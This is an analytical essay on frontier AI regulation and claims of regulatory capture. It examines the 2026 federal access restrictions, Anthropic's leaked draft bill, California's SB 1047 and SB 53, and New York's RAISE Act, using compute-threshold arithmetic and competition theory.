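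On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers whom officials had approved. It said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that on the same day the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, was still offline.

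These restrictions fell on the two leading companies. Anthropic's weaker models and those of its competitors stayed on sale. In Salop and Scheffman's terms, the leader's costs rose while its rivals' did not, which is the reverse of successful exclusion. Anthropic could afford the restrictions, as its annualized revenue grew from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by mid-August, according to Fortune. A startup with one product might not have survived even a few weeks off the market.

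A company that tries to frighten officials into restraining its competitors can also end up restrained itself. David Sacks, who by then co-led the president's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Amodei for alarming Washington about Mythos. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, argued that Anthropic had described its product as a munition until a government believed it. The June restrictions hurt Anthropic, but they are weak evidence of what it had hoped for.

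They are also an imperfect test of licensing. Anthropic had asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but it said the letter it received gave no specific details of the danger. The administration had been disputing military uses of Claude with the company since February, and some observers saw the directive as further punishment. A licensing law with published criteria might have distributed the burdens quite differently.

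### How approval creates a barrier

A licensing law could still protect incumbents in several ways, beginning with delay. A developer can charge the most for a frontier model only until a better one appears. If that takes six months, a 30-day review uses up about 17% of the period and a 90-day review half. According to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft of the June order allowed 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14. If those officials worked for leading developers, they evidently expected delay to hurt their companies more than it protected them.

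The effect of pre-release review on competition depends largely on which companies face it. A newcomer whose first model is under review has nothing else to sell, while an incumbent can keep selling its previous model. But if only the leading companies face review, a newcomer can use the delay to catch up.

Applications also involve fixed costs, such as lawyers, security staff and testing. A revenue threshold exempts the smallest firms, but a firm that reaches it must start paying these costs all at once. If compliance costs $20 million a year and the threshold is $500 million, a firm that reaches the threshold would have to spend 4% of its revenue. Some companies might choose to stay just below the threshold or sell themselves to a larger company.

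A third barrier is discretion, because an agency that can refuse approval without giving reasons can favour companies it likes, and newcomers cannot plan around rules they haven't seen. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained in June that the administration was deciding "company by company" who could use the newest models. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the government was also choosing which organisations could join the companies' early-access programmes. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the White House had described its vetting framework to a handful of technology companies but had not published the details.

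An incumbent that asks for a powerful regulator can't be sure that the regulator will be friendly. Regulatory discretion usually suits large companies, which have lobbyists and can reach senior officials. Altman spoke to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, two days before OpenAI announced the limited release of GPT-5.6. But Anthropic was valued at $965 billion and still lost access to its own market overnight.

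The regulator's dependence on the industry's expertise is probably the most lasting problem. Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, and Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. Even the flaw that apparently prompted the Fable directive came to light through Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer. If incumbents help write the tests, the tests will tend to resemble their existing practices, even if everyone involved is honest. A newcomer with a different approach to safety would then have to prove that its method is just as good.

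Amodei has supported Hassabis's idea of an AI body resembling FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Such a body would have plenty of expertise because it would draw on the AI companies, but that would also make it easier for them to capture.

### "A DMV for AI"

The argument about regulatory capture resumed in August 2026. On a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said he had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied that Amodei had said this. Sacks repeated his 2025 accusation that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture. Amodei replied on X on 15 August, which was unusual for him (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*).

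Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. He cited exemptions for companies with low revenue or training costs. He also cited a testing process Anthropic had recommended to the government, which would examine frontier models more rigorously than weaker ones. In his view, AI concentrates power regardless of the law because better models need more computing, but objective institutions can spread power out again, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mobs do.

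Sacks answered that any AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue American driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He argued that models would wait in line for testing and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same constraints. In a post that Fortune also quotes, he said that Amodei thought frontier AI was too powerful to spread widely, while his own side thought it was too powerful to leave in a few hands.

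Amodei's reply is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to destroy startups, but a weaker answer to a competitor the size of Meta or xAI, which no exemption would cover. He is also right in principle that regulation can constrain powerful companies, but that depends on the regulator staying independent of them.

Sacks was right that approval causes queues, but the administration he advised had created one in June without a statute or published criteria. By August, the choice was partly between an informal queue and a formal one. His claim about China is harder to assess. Fortune responded that some Chinese rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are already stricter than American ones. This answers only part of his argument, because labelling is a much lighter burden than safety testing before release.

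Fortune also observed that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite heavy regulation, although big chains probably find it easier to comply. The comparison shows that licensing and competition can coexist. It is less reassuring for AI, where a single model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and so few companies compete at the frontier that losing even one would matter.

### Anthropic's draft bill

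On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Critics had accused Anthropic for years of wanting rules too strict for its competitors, but safety advocates criticized this draft as too weak. They compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte had introduced in July.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June discussion draft. Under that draft, independent organisations would have audited frontier developers twice a year and reported to the head of the government's AI testing centre, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. The auditors would have had to refer imminent catastrophic risks to the attorney general or state attorneys general. LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best federal attempt so far, but opposed passing it without stronger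 federal powers and a narrower override of state law.

Anthropic's text also required outside evaluation, but it set no standards for evaluators and did not require them to be licensed. They would register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

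The draft made it difficult to block a model:

- The danger had to be foreseeable and imminent, and to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- It had to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- The Commerce Department had to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators.
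- The court had to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and stopped states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it might make dangerous models legally harder to stop, but preferred it to the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

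The draft seems inconsistent with Anthropic's own framework, which said that Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework. The framework also called for standards for independent evaluators, but under the draft the Commerce Department could never have set them. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the text was a partial translation of the framework for a few congressional offices. He promised to revise the override of state law and said that the damage thresholds came from existing California law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unconvinced, because lawmakers treat a company's draft as its request.

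According to the theory of raising rivals' costs, an incumbent using regulation against a risk-tolerant rival would want demanding audits, licensed evaluators and a regulator able to stop releases, provided that it could comply more cheaply than the rival could. Anthropic's draft would have been nearly useless for this purpose, because it would have given a careless competitor easy audits and a good chance of defeating the government in court.

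Capture can also mean that an industry obtains weak rules, the outcome most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared. The draft fits that meaning much better, because it would have protected all frontier developers from stricter state laws and only Congress could have tightened it later. Critics who accuse Anthropic of capture have to say which kind they mean, because if strict and weak proposals were equally good evidence of the same strategy, any proposal would support the accusation.

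A simpler explanation for the court requirement is that the government had shut down Anthropic's best models in June with a letter, which gave the company good reason to want a judge involved next time. Hashim read the draft as the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious administration. That motive is selfish but fairly reasonable, and it has little to do with competitors, though it doesn't explain the lax rules for evaluators.

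Amodei gave his account in an early December post that 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) translated in full into Chinese. He accepted that the override was too broad and that Anthropic should not have packaged the text like a complete bill. He wrote that he had not read it because the company was not making a serious push to pass it. This makes a calculated plan less likely, but it fits poorly with his assurance in August that Anthropic always makes its policy proposals very carefully.

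He also defended going through the courts. He argued that having to justify its decisions to a judge forces an agency to be disciplined, while an agency that can block whatever it likes may never develop a rigorous process and may end up approving too much. This is plausible, but he offered no examples. Court review can also be fast. Mowshowitz notes that under workplace-safety law, officials can obtain an emergency order against an imminent danger without first notifying the employer. Anthropic's draft would have been easier to defend if it had clearly offered the same speed.

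Amodei promised that Anthropic would support mandatory testing and audits, a power to block unsafe releases, and federal rules that mainly set a minimum for the states. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. If Anthropic then backs a bill with enforceable standards for evaluators, it will seem more likely that the October draft was rushed than that it was strategic.

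## California's SB 1047 and the compute threshold

California's SB 1047 relied on a compute threshold and did not require licences, which Congress was still discussing when the bill passed. State senator Scott Wiener published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill in February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Critics said it would protect big technology companies from competition, yet OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to it.

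### What the bill required

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model was "covered" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and that compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. From 2027 a state agency would have set the two compute figures, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar figures, apart from adjustments for inflation.

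Before training a covered model, the developer had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety plan and publish it with any necessary redactions. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) stressed that developers would not need a government agency's permission to train a model.

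The shutdown requirement covered only training runs and copies that the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to build a kill switch into weights that others had downloaded. An earlier draft was less clear because its wording limited the duty to controlled copies for modified models but not for the original model, as Andreessen Horowitz (2024) pointed out on 2 August. Wiener had always said he meant to exclude models beyond the developer's control, and the final text does so.

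The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. If the compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also sue for damages or ask a court to order the developer to stop the violation.

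The bill had been considerably tougher before Wiener amended it in August. Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, listed the changes. According to Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the amendments:

- abolished the Frontier Model Division, a proposed new regulator, and gave its main tasks to an existing agency;
- removed the threat of perjury charges for false statements about compliance;
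- limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat;
- asked developers for "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe;
- added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning;
- deleted a rule on uniform pricing.

The pricing rule had more to do with competition than with catastrophes. According to the June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), a developer selling access to a covered model would have had to publish a uniform price list, and could not have discriminated unlawfully or acted anticompetitively in deciding who got access. Anthropic (2024), an incumbent, helped get the rule removed by asking legislators in July to delete it, because it was unrelated to safety and might have unintended effects on the market. Startups had complained about it too, according to Calvin. The rule was the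 part of the bill that came closest to restricting access cutoffs, but it was subject to each developer's terms of service, so it might not have protected a customer whose product the terms prohibited.

### How the threshold worked

A developer can estimate its training compute before it starts. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to correct it. This gives a simple formula:

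training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, an open-weight model whose largest version had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 38% of the threshold. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens for a model of that size to reach the threshold.

The cost of 10²⁶ FLOP depends on the chips. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2024, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers normally use. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, one chip performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and the job takes about 69 million chip-hours. That would cost roughly $174 million at a rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, $139 million at $2, and $278 million at $4. At $2.50, Llama 3.1 would have cost about $66 million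 to train, and it fell below both the bill's compute and cost thresholds.

In 2024, almost any model that crossed the compute threshold would also have crossed the cost threshold. But if the price of an H100-hour fell below about $1.44, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost less than $100 million, and the bill would not cover a model trained with that much compute. The Assembly committee foresaw this and noted that the legislature might have to revise the dollar figure.

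Wiener chose a threshold of 10²⁶ partly because President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it and partly because it excluded every model then on the market. Wiener (2024) explained in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that testers had already examined those models for highly hazardous capabilities. The European Union had set its threshold ten times lower. Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer at Llama 3.1's level would cross 10²⁶ in about eight months.

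### Who took which side

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on 21 August. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that frontier AI was a matter of national security, that federal agencies had the expertise to regulate it, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Altman had also asked Congress for a licensing agency, so OpenAI was consistent about who should regulate. But Congress was not close to passing such a law and California was, so OpenAI was resisting the rule likely to bind it soonest, as it had with the EU's AI Act.

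Google and Meta both sent Wiener letters raising concerns, as ThePrint reported. The bill would have given Google duties as a developer and also required it, as a cloud provider, to check its customers. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that no agreed benchmarks existed for the safety tests and that the bill imposed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta published open weights, so it had the most to lose from any liability for what other people did with them.

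Anthropic did not support the bill in July. It wanted every developer spending over $100 million on a model to publish a safety plan, but did not want the state to decide what the plan contained. Under its proposal, unless a catastrophe was imminent, the state would punish a developer before any harm occurred only if it failed to publish or follow its plan, or lied about it. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. Wiener adopted many of Anthropic's amendments but not all of them. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain.

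Anthropic had little to lose from the amended bill, because it already had the kind of safety plan the bill required. It also observed that some other companies had no such plan, which means they would have had more work to do. This fits the theory of raising rivals' costs, but Anthropic's July requests do not. A company that wanted to burden careless competitors would have kept the new regulator and its power to enforce standards, but Anthropic asked the legislature to remove both.

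The August letter also bears on whether Anthropic has been consistent. In it, Anthropic predicted that stricter rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once developers knew what worked, and cited aerospace as an industry where such rules succeed. It proposed its regulator modelled on aviation 22 months later. Between the two, when it endorsed SB 53, California's later transparency law, Anthropic criticized the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047, a harsher judgment than it had given of that bill at the time.

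Elon Musk supported the bill, writing on X on 26 August that California should probably pass it. His company xAI was assembling a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis. On the assumptions above, that cluster could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month, so the bill would soon have applied to xAI. It would also have imposed the same duties on OpenAI, his bitter rival. Musk's support passes the self-application test more clearly than Anthropic's does, although xAI's compliance costs are unknown.

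The investors who opposed SB 1047 said they were defending small companies. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that it held stakes in nearly 100 AI firms, including open-source developers, and that the bill would handicap entrepreneurs "to the benefit of big tech". Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, warned that the bill could "undermine competition", according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). Andrew Ng, who invests in AI startups, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li also opposed it (Fortune, 2024). Li said the bill might protect big tech, although her institute receives money from Google and IBM, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. If anything, that funding would have given her a reason not to say so.

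### Whether incumbents were behind it

The charge of regulatory capture depends partly on the claim that leading AI companies wrote or wanted the bill, but the record mostly contradicts this. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Assembly committee's list of registered opponents includes many trade associations, among them the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which has Google and Meta as members. In a coalition letter published by CCIA (2024) in late August, the signatories complained that the amendments had left most of the bill's main problems unsolved, including "untenable" liability.

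Some opponents instead attributed the bill to effective altruism (EA), a movement concerned partly with preventing catastrophes. Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, dismissed the bill's supporters as "EA just doing EA things". Fortune noted that some of these groups had received money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic, which is the closest thing to a link between the sponsors and an incumbent. That link is weak, since Anthropic declined to support the bill five months after Wiener introduced it.

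Incumbents did influence the bill's text. Amendments removed the proposed new regulator and reduced the threat of penalties, partly because Anthropic asked for both changes. But startups and open-source developers also wanted a weaker bill. If this was regulatory capture, it made the rules more lenient, which benefited nearly every developer the bill covered.

### Whether small firms would have paid

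Andreessen Horowitz called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless," arguing that even young AI startups had training costs above it. It cited several startups that had raised more than $100 million from investors. But the threshold applied to compute spending on a single model, so a startup could raise $300 million and train three models without exceeding it.

The firm also counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, including Llama 3.1, and predicted that the bill would soon cover many more. But that was the threshold for fine-tuning a model already covered, and none of the three would have been covered under the threshold for new models. The firm was right that the draft it read set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, and that the new regulator could have changed the compute figure after 2027. The August amendments fixed this by adding the $10 million minimum, which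 no agency could change.

The Chamber of Progress, another trade group, made nearly the opposite argument. It told the committee that the bill would entrench incumbents by favouring models built on top of theirs over entirely new ones. The argument has some merit, because a startup that lightly modified a covered model had no duties of its own. But that exemption existed to protect startups, and Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill had no such exemption.

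Fixed compliance costs would have been hardest on ambitious newcomers just above the threshold. But if compliance cost $5 million a year, for example, it would add only 5% to the cost of a $100 million training run, a much smaller effect than the critics described.

The bill could still have raised costs for small firms indirectly. Many startups build on open-weight models because they cannot afford to train their own, as Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained. If liability persuaded Meta to stop publishing weights, those startups would have had to buy access from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. An exemption for small firms could not have prevented this.

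### Liability for other people's changes

The critics had a stronger case about developers' responsibility for models that others modified. The bill required developers to consider what other people might do to a model after its release, including removing its safeguards. The original developer remained the only one with duties under the bill unless someone else fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

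The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could meet this obligation. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. According to OpenAI, a customer could begin to change a model's behaviour with 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at 200,000 tokens, or one for every 65 million in the original training. Yet responsibility would move to the person making the changes only after they had used nearly a third of the compute needed to train a covered model. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that build or distribute open software, warned Wiener on 8 August that the bill could harm the open-source community.

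Wiener, one of the sponsors, answered that anyone injured by an AI model could already sue its developer under ordinary negligence law, whatever the model cost to train. He also said, wrongly, that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe. Even the final bill allowed a court order before any harm. Calvin, another sponsor, explained that a developer would be liable only if its model "materially enabled" the harm, so it would not be responsible if a criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

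Calvin's answer covers the easy cases, but someone who strips the safeguards from a $100 million model usually could not have trained one, so the model's developer would still have been exposed in the case Meta feared most. To hold the developer liable, the state would have had to show that it failed to take reasonable care, and a court would have compared its safety plan with those of similar developers. The developer could not have used its licence to shift liability to users, because the bill voided any contract that did so in exchange for access.

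The bill's final wording may have accidentally narrowed this liability. It counted a lightly fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" of the original model only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that definition excluded the cheap fine-tuning at the center of the debate. A court might still have held that the original model had materially enabled the harm.

A company that keeps its model behind an API can watch for misuse and block the user. Meta cannot do this once it releases a model's weights, so the same duty of care would have been harder for Meta to meet than for OpenAI. The inability to stop misuse also makes a dangerous open-weight model harder to contain, so the heavier burden on Meta does not make the duty a disguised attack on open weights. Anthropic argued that a laptop maker cannot prevent a terrorist from using its product, whereas AI developers can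 train models to refuse. This argument is weaker for open weights because users can train the refusals away. The bill would probably have given closed models a competitive advantage, but OpenAI and Google opposed it even though they stood to gain from that.

### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the threshold and did not accuse anyone of regulatory capture. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model, so a large model would face strict standards even for trivial tasks, while a smaller one making critical decisions would face none. He accepted that California should act before a catastrophe, without waiting for Congress if necessary, but wanted rules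 based more firmly on evidence.

The Office of Senator Scott Wiener answered that the veto message faulted the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much, and that the veto left powerful AI companies with no binding restrictions. Newsom's two complaints can both be true of a rule based on size, which will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. But his remedy conflicts with what the bill's other opponents wanted. The size threshold kept small companies out of the bill's scope. A law based on each system's risk would have reached startups with dangerous specialised models, and every startup would have had to find out whether the law covered it.

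### Capable models below the line

Newsom's objection to the threshold has held up well, partly because training costs have been falling, a trend Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in 2023. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026 and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2027. At 2024 chip prices, the cost would drop from $174 million to about $6 million over the three years.

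Three months after the veto, a Chinese company showed that a strong model could fall far below the bill's thresholds. DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and reported results close to those of the leading American models. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a thirtieth of SB 1047's compute threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments and salaries, but it is far below the bill's $100 million cost threshold.

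Distillation creates another gap because it takes only a small part of the compute used to train the original model. SB 1047 defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a covered model, but a distilled model can have entirely new weights. Such a model would not have been a derivative, and if it cost little enough to train, it would not have been a covered model either. Its developer would then have had none of the bill's duties.

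The state agency could have lowered the compute threshold in 2027, but this would have had little effect while the $100 million minimum remained. On the earlier assumptions, $100 million bought about 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, so lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would not have covered any model that cost less than $100 million. As chips became cheaper, the dollar minimum would have exempted larger and larger models. It would have protected startups from an overzealous agency, along with any risk-tolerant rival that had learned to train cheaply.

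SB 1047 would therefore have done little to restrain a company like DeepSeek, and for the same reason little to protect the public from it. The bill could reach rich rivals such as Meta and xAI. In Wiener's 2025 follow-up, SB 53, legislators added a revenue test to the compute test and dropped the shutdown requirement, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Revenue is a better measure than compute of whether a company can afford lawyers and auditors, but a worse measure of danger, since a developer that gives its weights away may earn very little from them.

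## State transparency laws and the charge that Anthropic sought capture

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills, which set the same compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, while SB 53 mainly requires them to publish what they are doing to prevent one. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul approved that December, takes a similar approach. David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act are a good test of whether he was right.

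### What the two laws require

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model on basic facts such as its intended uses. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The developer may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger.

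Heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it;
- review the framework every year and justify any material change within 30 days;
- summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and state how far outside evaluators took part;
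- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models inside the company.

To address opponents' concerns, legislators dropped the bill's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

New York's law became milder too. The original RAISE Act counted a developer as large if it had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Hochul approved it on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's, according to the law firm Davis Polk. They adopted the $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely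 with California* reports. Some differences remain. For example, New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |
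| Large developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the state's financial regulator |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |

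SB 53 contains no estimate of developers' compliance costs, so the best guide is the work involved, which is mostly staff time and hardly varies with sales. If a large developer needed 20 specialists at $500,000 a year each, it would spend $10 million a year, or 2% of revenue for a company just over the law's $500 million revenue threshold. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. At that pace, the same team would cost Anthropic about 0.03% of revenue, and the largest fine under SB 53, $1 million, would equal about 16 minutes of revenue.

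### Sacks's accusation and the replies

On 13 October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". His remedy was fairly modest: AI companies should be open about what they are building and listen to people's concerns, according to 404 Media.

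Sacks replied on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of regulatory capture and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", Pietsch reported. Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic and the administration agreed in many areas (The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

Amodei replied a week later that he believed Anthropic and the administration both wanted AI to benefit Americans and America to keep its lead, according to Crypto News Navigator. He also pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. Anthropic would lose sales if the companies that build products on Claude went out of business. This is a good reply for those companies, but it does not cover a startup that trains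 its own models and competes with Anthropic.

Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" is doubtful in the case of SB 53. Wiener had been trying to regulate frontier models since 2023, and Anthropic had declined to support SB 1047 before its August 2024 amendments. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only in September 2025, when the bill was close to passing. The legislature also drew on a report by a working group that Newsom had set up after vetoing SB 1047. One of the group's leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047.

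Anthropic's ideas did influence SB 53, though. The law closely follows the design the company proposed for SB 1047 in July 2024, in which developers write their own safety plans and must publish and follow them. Anthropic had therefore held much the same view for over a year before Sacks's accusation, and the law also binds Anthropic itself. Still, California's law is close to what a leading developer requested, which is a reason to ask whom it burdens.

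### Which rivals the laws could hurt

State transparency laws burden startups the least. In New York, a company that only builds on other developers' models is not a frontier developer, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. California also excludes such companies, because its definition covers only those that train a frontier model. At 2024 chip prices, the compute to train one cost well over $100 million. Under California's SB 53, the few startups that can afford this must provide a short report with each model and notice of serious incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

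Sacks may have had other state laws in mind. Legislatures have considered many AI bills on subjects such as hiring and chatbots, and a small company without lawyers can struggle to keep track of them. But he would then need evidence that Anthropic was behind those bills, and Clark's essay doesn't provide it.

SB 53 would more plausibly hurt a large developer with weak safety practices, which would have to write, publish and follow a framework. But the law lets developers decide most of what their frameworks contain, including their risk thresholds and safeguards. A risk-tolerant rival could comply easily by publishing a vague framework with few commitments. A cautious developer that makes detailed commitments has more that it could break, so in this respect the law exposes Anthropic to more fines than it does a careless competitor. The state also cannot delay a release, so no rival loses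 sales while waiting for approval.

The whistleblower rules probably put more pressure on such a rival. Safety employees can report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general or a federal authority, and can sue if their employer punishes them for it. A company that ignores its own researchers' warnings has more to lose from this than one that acts on them. The rules fit the hazard well because they burden developers for being careless.

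Open-weight developers are better off under SB 53 than they would have been under SB 1047. Publishing a frontier model's weights counts as deploying it, so the reporting duties apply, but the law adds no liability for what others do with a downloaded model. An open-weight developer may have fewer incidents to report than a company with an API, because it must report only the incidents it discovers and cannot see how most people use its model.

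Neither law covers models trained with as little compute as DeepSeek-V3, which used about a thirtieth of the threshold. The original RAISE Act might have covered a few of them. According to Mondaq, it included models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million, although the developer also needed $100 million in total spending to count as large. The final definition in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* relies on training compute alone. It omits the distillation clause, which incumbents would have wanted to keep if they had meant to use the law against companies that copy their models.

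The companies with the best case against the revenue threshold are those about to cross it. A developer whose revenue grows from $490 million to $510 million takes on the full duties the following year. On the earlier assumptions, those duties cost 2% of revenue, which is a nuisance but unlikely to stop a company growing that fast. New York's original spending test would have been harsher, because it could have applied to a startup that had spent $100 million on training and sold nothing.

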